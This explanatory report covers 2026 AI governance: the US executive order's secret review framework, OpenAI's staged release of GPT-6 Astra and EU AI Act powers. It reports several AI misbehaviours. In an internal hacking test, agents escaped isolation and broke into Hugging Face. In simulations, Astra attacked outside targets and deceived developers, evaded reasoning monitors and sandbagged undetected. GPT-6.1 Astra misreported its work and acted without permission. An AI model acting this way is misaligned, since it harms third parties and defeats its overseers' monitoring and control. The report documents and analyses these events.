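On 11 July, two days after GPT-5.6's general release, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the models in an internal test, not for a customer.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July and blamed a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not released. After a longer investigation, it published a more precise account on 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal research model, about the same size as Sol and never intended for release, had driven most of the attack. Copies of Sol had reproduced one of the attack methods and moved some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

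The test measured how well models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. As is common in a dangerous-capability evaluation, OpenAI had weakened the models' tendency to refuse such tasks and switched off the classifiers that it applies to customers' use. It ran the models as agents in an isolated environment. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to exchange messages, got onto the internet and searched other companies' systems for the answers.

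Much of this happened while the government was reviewing GPT-5.6:

| Date in 2026 | Release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's internal systems |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the internet without permission |
| 26 June | Preview for about 20 customers begins | Agents gain administrator access to an internal software server |
| 5 July | | OpenAI opens a security incident after the server fails |
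| 8 July | News reports say the public release will go ahead | Agents regain internet access after OpenAI rebuilds the server |
| 9 July | General release | An agent breaks into an application on another company's cloud service |
| 11 July | | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 19 July | | An OpenAI security alert leads staff to the activity |

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later without knowing who was behind it, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

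The government's review almost certainly did not cover the research model, because OpenAI was not asking to release it. The reviewers also could not easily have learned about the early warning signs. The OpenAI leaders who handled the server failure did not know the agents had been communicating with each other, so they could not have told CAISI.

It is less certain whether the review covered this kind of behaviour in Sol. According to public accounts, officials were concerned about its skills in hacking, coding and biology, which matter most if customers misuse them. UK AISI's network exercise likewise measured what the model could do when told to attack. A score on such a test does not show whether a model would attack anyone unprompted, and even a lower-scoring model might do so if its task seems impossible.

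Others had tested for behaviour closer to what went wrong. OpenAI reported in its system card that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks, although this was still rare. According to the Center for AI Safety, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, caught Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. OpenAI later identified attempts to cheat as a main cause of the attack. These findings gave reviewers a reason to ask how OpenAI supervised its own agents, although they did not predict a break-in at another company.

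Asking that question might have revealed a serious gap in OpenAI's monitoring. The company already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

A list of approved customers could not have prevented the damage, which came from a test that OpenAI itself ran with weakened safeguards. Testing adds to the risk, so government testers who work with unprotected models need isolation that those models cannot escape. Reviews conducted only at a model's release will also miss such dangers, because companies use their models internally for months beforehand.

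The case for keeping Sol on sale was still fairly strong. OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the test when run with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the research model.

Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that by 4 August federal agencies could use GPT-5.6 through a government-authorised version of ChatGPT. The government had treated Fable 5 far more harshly over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. The weakened safeguards in OpenAI's test justify some of this difference, but probably not all of it.

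## The June 2026 executive order and its unpublished testing framework

When officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, the government had not finished the procedure for such requests that President Trump had ordered three weeks earlier. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 gave several agencies 60 days to create a secret test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary process for developers to show new models to the government. The agencies finished on time, but the White House did not publish the process.

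### What the order says

Section 3 of the order, which deals with new models, puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge. The Commerce Department is only one of the bodies they must consult. The order does not mention CAISI.

The order, as published in the Federal Register, requires the agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored. Because the benchmark covers only hacking, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the order unless it also met the hacking threshold.

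Under the voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model they are building counts as covered. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and choose those partners together with officials.

Developers risk losing their most valuable secrets when they hand over an unreleased model. The order therefore subjects government access to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves the details to the framework. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* advised developers to insist on legal and technical assurances before sharing anything.

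An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A commentary in the LessWrong discussion *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* described the order's shorter window as a very small concession and the only major difference from a leaked version of the draft.

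### One imagined model, from benchmark to release

Imagine that a company called Northlight has almost finished a closed model called Heron. In the company's own tests, Heron has turned several known browser flaws into working attacks. In February Northlight asks the government whether Heron is a covered frontier model, which the order allows but does not require.

The NSA runs the benchmark, but the order does not specify whether the agency should test Heron with its safeguards on or off, and that choice could decide the result. The order refers to capabilities, so the agency probably tests Heron with them off. If so, Northlight could not get Heron out of the category by building a better classifier.

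The order has no pass mark for release. If Heron crosses the threshold, the label does not mean that the model is too dangerous to sell, and a lower score would not have certified it as safe. The order does not require the director to give reasons or offer Northlight an appeal, and it states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

On 1 March Northlight gives officials access. The order does not specify what they should test or whether they should share their findings. If they find a serious flaw, the order does not require Northlight to fix it, and it gives officials no power to extend the 30 days.

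Meanwhile, Northlight and the government choose Heron's first users. The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get access to covered models where appropriate. But there are no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. If Northlight proposes a Canadian bank and officials object, the order doesn't specify who decides.

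The government's 30 days end on 31 March, and the partners start using Heron. The order counts the window back from the release to partners, though news reports often describe it as a delay before public release. If the partner stage lasts 13 days, as the GPT-5.6 preview did, the public gets Heron on 13 April, 43 days after the government did. A 90-day window counted the same way would have made the total 103 days.

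The order does not say whether Northlight must report a jailbreak that a customer finds in July, who decides whether to take Heron offline, what evidence would be needed to restore access, or whether a retrained Heron needs another review. Officials who want to stop the model would have to use another law, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order.

### What happened to the framework

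The framework was due on 1 August. On Monday 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

The next day, staff from the Office of the National Cyber Director went through the framework with more than ten companies at the White House (Gao, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended along with the three companies that had seen the draft. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, wrote that the companies agreed to the arrangement. The framework may not have been finished, since Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model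 evaluation framework*, called it a draft and said attendees had suggested another event to discuss it.

Public knowledge of the framework comes mainly from people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it applies only to closed models that are among the most advanced and could endanger national security, but gives no clear way to judge either condition. The national security condition sounds broader than the order, which mentions only hacking. If the account is right, officials could try to apply the framework to a model because of its biology skills.

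Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. During the review, developers or the government would keep a model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Employees would have limited access. Nolan understood these employees to be the developer's own staff, which would make the limit one of the few rules anywhere on how companies use unreleased models internally.

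Such a limit would have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of it. Unless the limit exempts engineers who have to fix the problems reviewers find, it could also hinder their work.

No single office is in charge of the reviews. Gao reported that Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick were leading the work together. On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). By the end of the month, the task force was shaping the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

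The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know. One open question was whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had already lost access to Anthropic's models once because of a US order. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the new task force has changed anything without the text of the August framework.

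OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a model going through the voluntary review among the releases of autumn 2026. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that Altman called the review a "productive process". Other models may have gone through it unannounced, since the order does not require either side to disclose a review. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but the agencies were still writing the framework then.

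### Should the rules be secret?

The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, with good reason. A developer could train a model on published test questions, or stop just short of a published threshold to avoid a review. A foreign intelligence service might also learn from the questions which systems the NSA considers weak and which attacks the agency expects AI to be able to carry out soon.

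These reasons apply much less to the framework, which the order does not classify. A hostile government would gain little from knowing who signs off on a review or how a hospital can become a trusted partner. Details of how officials store unreleased models could help a thief, but officials could omit those details. The White House official who spoke to Axios gave no security reason and said only that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone".

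Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. They ranged from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of it, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They added that Congress needed the framework because lawmakers were working on their own rules.

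Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that led the letter, had earlier compared the reviews to bank regulation, where outside auditors know what counts as a violation (*White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*). The comparison supports a middle course, since American bank regulators publish their rules but keep each bank's examination rating confidential. The White House could likewise publish the review procedure but keep the benchmark and each model's score secret.

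Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, gives the hypothetical example of officials making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaving out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders could not rule it out without a published list of partners.

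Smaller developers have a more practical complaint. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its briefings, although Forlini's sources said some smaller firms attended on 4 August. The review is unlikely to affect most of these companies for now, since Axios' sources expected it to pass over many companies with less advanced systems. But a small company that caught up with its larger competitors would not know when a review was likely, how to prepare or how much time to allow before a launch, while those competitors would.

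The framework excludes open models, whose weights are published, and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released. Nolan reports two views of how this affects competition. The exemption could help developers trying to catch up by sparing them a regulatory hurdle, or it could hurt them if customers come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds. Testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot recall an open model. Officials may have reasoned that a voluntary American review would never cover Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, whose open models worry Washington most, and would only slow their American competitors. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also argue that open models increase competition and help defenders. These are arguments against restricting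 open models, but they don't justify preventing an American developer from volunteering one for testing.

### How voluntary is the review?

The order's text supports lawyers' reading of it as a limited measure. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* stressed that the framework is expressly voluntary and not a licensing system, and Jenner & Block called the order "limited by design". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) agreed that the order imposes no formal obligations on developers, but interpreted it as recognition that the government may need some role in releasing powerful models.

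Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) said the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight and suggested that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their launch plans. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) said the voluntary framework had mandatory implications and noted that an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator, decides which models it covers. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) said developers faced an immediate decision about whether, when and on what terms to take part.

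A developer cannot opt out of the whole system, because the NSA can assess a model whether or not its maker takes part (Breaking Defense, 2026). If a company does not hand over its model, the NSA can presumably test it as an ordinary customer once the model is on sale. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that the agency would use "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The label has no legal effect under the order, but every other agency will know from it that the model is a capable hacking tool.

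The clause against licensing says only that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. It does not stop officials from imposing one under a different law, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. The Center for American Progress called the export controls on Anthropic's models a "stark contradiction" of the order. The controls contradicted the order's spirit but probably not its text. This does not settle whether export law allowed them.

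Many observers concluded that the government had, in effect, created a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made that argument on 26 June, citing the shutdown of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) had described the request to OpenAI as the first time the government had pre-emptively asked an American AI company to restrict a launch. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually opposes regulation, complained of a "de facto licensing regime". Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst, told Gao that it was a system of soft compliance, because companies could not realistically refuse once the White House decided that a model was a security risk.

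The review still differs from a licence. No law penalises a developer for skipping it, the government's access ends after 30 days at most, and the order does not require anyone to approve the release. If a large developer declined the review and launched its model without trouble, that would be good evidence that the review is voluntary in practice.

But a company thinking of declining would have to consider what happened to Fable 5, along with Kessler's warning in July that BIS had tools to use against companies that did not take part. Declining would save a few weeks but put its main product at risk. For the makers of the most capable closed models, the review is therefore voluntary in law but very hard to refuse in practice. In some ways this is worse for them than a licensing law, which would normally set criteria, decision deadlines and a right of appeal.

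The government also makes requests outside the framework. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). Both companies had told the government that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, said the companies had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods. It did not announce a pause. Section 3 covers testing and early access to a model, not what a company may study with it. The request is therefore even more informal than the one OpenAI received about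 GPT-5.6, though it came from the agency whose director decides which models are covered.

Companies may also have to explain their cooperation to others. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale expected more congressional oversight after the November elections and advised AI companies to review their past dealings with the government. It also advised them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these matched their legal obligations and what they were telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

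## OpenAI's pause and staged release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, days after the White House finished its voluntary framework, OpenAI slowed work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra. The company was following its own frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and no government had ordered the slowdown. No customer lost access, because Astra was not yet on sale.

### What OpenAI paused, and why

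OpenAI had already stopped some of its research in July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how the company halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it meant to release. The pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had played no part in the attack.

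Internal evaluations over a few days prompted the August pause. They showed large gains in coding and hacking, and experts at OpenAI agreed that the company could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the framework's top level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was pausing any internal activity with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

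Only OpenAI's own staff therefore lost access, and only for some of their work. Some training and testing of Astra already met the rules, but on 18 August a significant number of projects were still waiting. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first.

To resume, a project had to run any code written by a model in a strongly isolated environment, with network controls to ensure that one break-in could not open a path to the internet or to OpenAI's other systems. The company also encrypted its stored copies of Astra and began monitoring the model, including its reasoning, whenever it was used with tools. If the monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing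 cost of the work it covers.

The largest training run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says the company restarted the run once new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. OpenAI did not publish a measurable standard for the restart, so outsiders cannot check what had changed between 18 and 28 August.

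On 7 August, OpenAI promised to test Astra's capabilities with "relevant government agencies". Its later accounts of the restart don't mention any government tester, and no public record shows that CAISI or UK AISI took part in lifting the pause.

### What "Critical" means

A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks that exploit them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a complete new attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. A hardened system is one that its owners have set up to resist attack.

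At this level, the framework requires safeguards during development, because a model that can attack well-protected systems could do harm before any customer uses it. OpenAI has to guard against criminals using the model and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody requested.

Before release, OpenAI must judge that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the company's leadership made the decision. They relied on a longer report about the safeguards, parts of which OpenAI keeps private because they could help attackers.

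### The evidence that Astra reached it

Some of Astra's most impressive scores are weak evidence of its abilities. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 attack tasks based on known Chrome flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

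Tests on real products were more convincing. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety but could not offer it ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that their copy lacked some of the official version's protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control.

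Irregular, the security company that had also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, ran the only outside tests of hacking ability that OpenAI described in the card.

| Test | Run by | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code (best of four tries) | OpenAI | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Breaking software like that used to contain OpenAI's own models | OpenAI | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
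| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | Irregular | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once | Irregular | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that attackers using the model could pose a "meaningful risk to real-world systems". But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

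Astra's reported results only partly fit OpenAI's definition of Critical, which refers to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI described success against one browser and one operating system, so a strict reader could have rated Astra just below Critical in September. The higher rating was still sensible because tests can only show the minimum a model can do. The risk of leaving a very capable hacking tool poorly guarded outweighed the time and money OpenAI might lose by overrating it.

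### What UK AISI found before the release

The British institute's contribution to the system card covered Astra's behaviour and how well people could monitor it, but not its hacking ability. The institute could read at least some of the model's raw reasoning, but said limited time had reduced the depth of its work.

One test closely resembled the conditions behind the Hugging Face attack. UK AISI gave Astra a very difficult simulated hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects and invented identities to deceive their developers, sometimes making honest contributions first to win their trust. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of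 500 runs. Other AI models simulated all the outside systems, so no real project was at risk.

*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported a much higher rate in late September. The figures probably come from different versions of the test.

In its own closest test, OpenAI gave models nearly impossible hacking tasks and planted an easier target nearby that they were not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did, which suggested that the problem was solved. OpenAI warned that a score of zero did not prove that Astra would respect every boundary, and UK AISI's result shows that the warning was justified.

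Astra often suspected that UK AISI's exercise was a simulation, so its behavior in a real network is hard to predict. If it attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the 12% overstates the danger. But UK AISI was still investigating this, and according to the card, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before real incidents.

UK AISI also found that Astra might be able to hide its intentions from monitors that read its written reasoning. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that UK AISI estimated at about 31 minutes of work, compared with less than four for Sol. It also followed instructions about how its written reasoning should look in 93% of samples, up from 48%. UK AISI did not test whether Astra actually escapes monitoring, and it ran out of time to study this in longer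 tasks where the model acts as an agent.

OpenAI's internal tests were consistent with this. Astra usually went undetected when told to perform badly on purpose and hide it. On one set of questions, a monitor given only the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's.

Apollo Research, a private group that tests models for deception, had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. In 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model was allowed to reason, its reasoning included a suspicion that it was being tested. Apollo therefore concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

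OpenAI released Astra despite these doubts. It argued that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security restrictions and that monitors can catch many serious problems when they also see a model's actions. In its published account, OpenAI did not make release conditional on a particular result from UK AISI.

The American government's role is even less clear. Altman called the federal review of Astra productive, so officials probably examined it before the launch. But neither OpenAI nor CAISI has published an account of what American testers tried or found. For its evidence on jailbreaks, OpenAI cited its own tests, four unnamed private organisations and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks.

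### The safeguards and the staged release

Astra went on sale with several layers of protection. Its training made it refuse 91.5% of a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI had designed those prompts to defeat earlier models, which makes Sol look worse. Classifiers add a second check, and accounts that seem risky get a stricter version of the model. The four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for seriousness. OpenAI's own searches did find some that got help building attacks, and the company says it put fixes in place.

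A newer monitoring layer checks whether Astra is exceeding its instructions. It can pause or end a conversation, but it runs while the model is working, so a harmful action may happen first. For some API requests, it can only issue an alert.

On 3 September OpenAI opened Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for people who do defensive security work. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the aim was to let businesses fix vulnerabilities first. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would get access "in the coming days".

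*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Apologizes for Chaotic GPT-6 Astra Rollout* describes strong complaints from subscribers to the expensive Pro plan, who had to wait while corporate security teams got access first. Altman apologised and announced that all paid plans now had access. If defenders had only a few days' lead, they had time to start looking for flaws, but a large company would hardly have had time to fix them.

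The longer-lasting restriction limits what Astra will do for each user. OpenAI said a small group of testers would get Astra's advanced hacking abilities first. Other defenders would get access in phases through Daybreak Blue, a version of the service that relaxes some safeguards for approved defensive work. Individuals must verify their identity and turn on extra account security to use Daybreak Blue.

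In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a short attack proving that a flaw is real with ordinary safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised practice attacks, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Astra also completed every task that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. But it fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of more arbitrary hacking requests, because Daybreak Blue still blocks most work outside its defensive purpose.

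Some of this work is only loosely defensive, because a short attack that proves a flaw exists can also be the start of a real one. Preventing misuse therefore depends heavily on how well OpenAI checks applicants and monitors what they do. Officials had commented on the names of GPT-5.6 Sol's first customers, but organisations that want Daybreak access apply to OpenAI.

### Why OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra

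OpenAI planned to launch an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users the truth about what it had or had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Ha, 2026) quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

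OpenAI made the decision. The news reports do not say which executive made it, or that any government asked for it. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its behavior, which a capability threshold like Critical does not measure, and hacking ability was not the stated problem.

OpenAI never published its standard for release, but its decisions are consistent with comparing each model to the previous one. It released GPT-6 Astra, which behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of its tests but was harder to monitor, and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra. Such a rule stops a company from releasing a model that behaves worse than its predecessor, but its strictness depends on the first model used for comparison. Sol was one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, so being better than Sol was not a very demanding standard.

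OpenAI's release notes (2026) show that, despite the withdrawal, the company released GPT-6.1 Sol, a different model in the same series, starting with Pro users.

Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, welcomed the decision but complained that without mandatory testing standards, "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing". He had asked OpenAI to reconsider releasing GPT-6 Astra and was still waiting for answers, according to his post in lamplighter (2026), *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns*. The withdrawal is nevertheless good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a product, because the company gave up a launch planned within weeks and a more capable model to sell.

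### The British test published in December

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the government test of Astra's hacking ability that had been missing from the September system card. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers that model and a newer one, also publicly available by then. A cyber range is a simulated network built for practising attacks.

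*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes Zero Energy as an imitation of the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months building it in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's computer security authority. Zero Energy has stronger defences than many practice networks and lacks the weakness their designers plant for attackers to find, so a model has to discover a route that the network's builders did not know about.

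GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had usually completed the institute's easier network exercise, never solved Zero Energy.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute found that the median run cost $168. A professional team would charge far more to test a company's network.

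The test conditions favoured the models. UK AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A real security team might have noticed the intrusion within the first hour. Twelve successes out of twelve are also consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which would still be alarming.

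The test came too late to affect the release of GPT-6 Astra, but it is relevant to several later decisions. It is better evidence than anything in the September card for the second condition of the Critical level, a complete new attack on a hardened target. UK AISI says the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models, so it is harder for OpenAI to justify relaxing its safeguards by arguing that it was too cautious in September.

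It also shows how much depends on those safeguards. If FAR.AI's July estimate of more than $14,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly right for GPT-6.2 Astra too, an attacker would spend many times more on getting past the safeguards than on the break-in itself. A cheap jailbreak would therefore be much more serious for this model than for Sol, and would give OpenAI a stronger reason to narrow access quickly.

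UK AISI expects to test other companies' models, and the results could help officials judge whether a competitor's model needs similar restrictions. The results could also make decisions like the one about Fable 5 less arbitrary, but only if governments agree on how a successful attack should affect access. UK AISI did not propose a rule for this.

Some of the most useful responses do not involve access to the models. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now. That advice would hold even if OpenAI withdrew both models, since other developers may soon match them.

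The institute will need a harder test to tell the next models apart. It had expected Zero Energy to last for some time, but the models solved it on their first try. Zero Energy took five months to build, longer than OpenAI took to go from releasing GPT-5.6 Sol to offering GPT-6.2 Astra.

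## Legal powers to halt and restore a model: the EU AI Act and the bills in the US Congress

The British test gave a clear result about GPT-6.2 Astra, but no law connected that result to a decision about access, and the same was true in the American cases. A statute can fill this gap by specifying in advance who may stop a model, what that official must show, how long the order lasts and what the developer must prove to end it.

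The EU AI Act already provides powers to halt and restore a model. The US Congress had several bills before it but had passed none by early December 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Publication helps outsiders hold a company to its own policy but doesn't give anyone the power to halt a model.

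The Fable 5 episode, in which Amazon's jailbreak exposed flaws that weaker models could also find, is a useful test of each regime.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts the European Commission in charge of regulating general-purpose AI models, and the Commission's AI Office carries out most of this regulation. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

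Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents a developer must keep and any other information needed to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. A scientific panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to send a request.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model to judge compliance when the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation.

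Under Article 93, the Commission may then request, "where necessary and appropriate", that a developer meet certain duties under the Act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act calls this a request, a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act sets a clearer threshold for the milder measures than for a recall. The Commission can request steps to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model has no such condition. A court would probably still expect at least as much evidence for a recall, since EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

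A developer can avoid a formal measure by offering commitments. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company before requesting a measure. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers steps to reduce the risk, the Commission can issue a decision that makes them binding and declares that there are no further grounds for action. Unlike Article 93, the similar procedure in EU competition law lists the circumstances in which the Commission may reopen a case, such as when a company breaks its commitments. The AI Act's article on fines covers companies that ignore a requested measure, but doesn't expressly mention those that break a commitment.

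Developers of new models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers under Articles 91 to 93, and its power to fine these developers, began only on 2 August 2026, a month after Fable 5 returned. The Commission therefore could not have used them in June, and there is little practice yet to show how it will use them.

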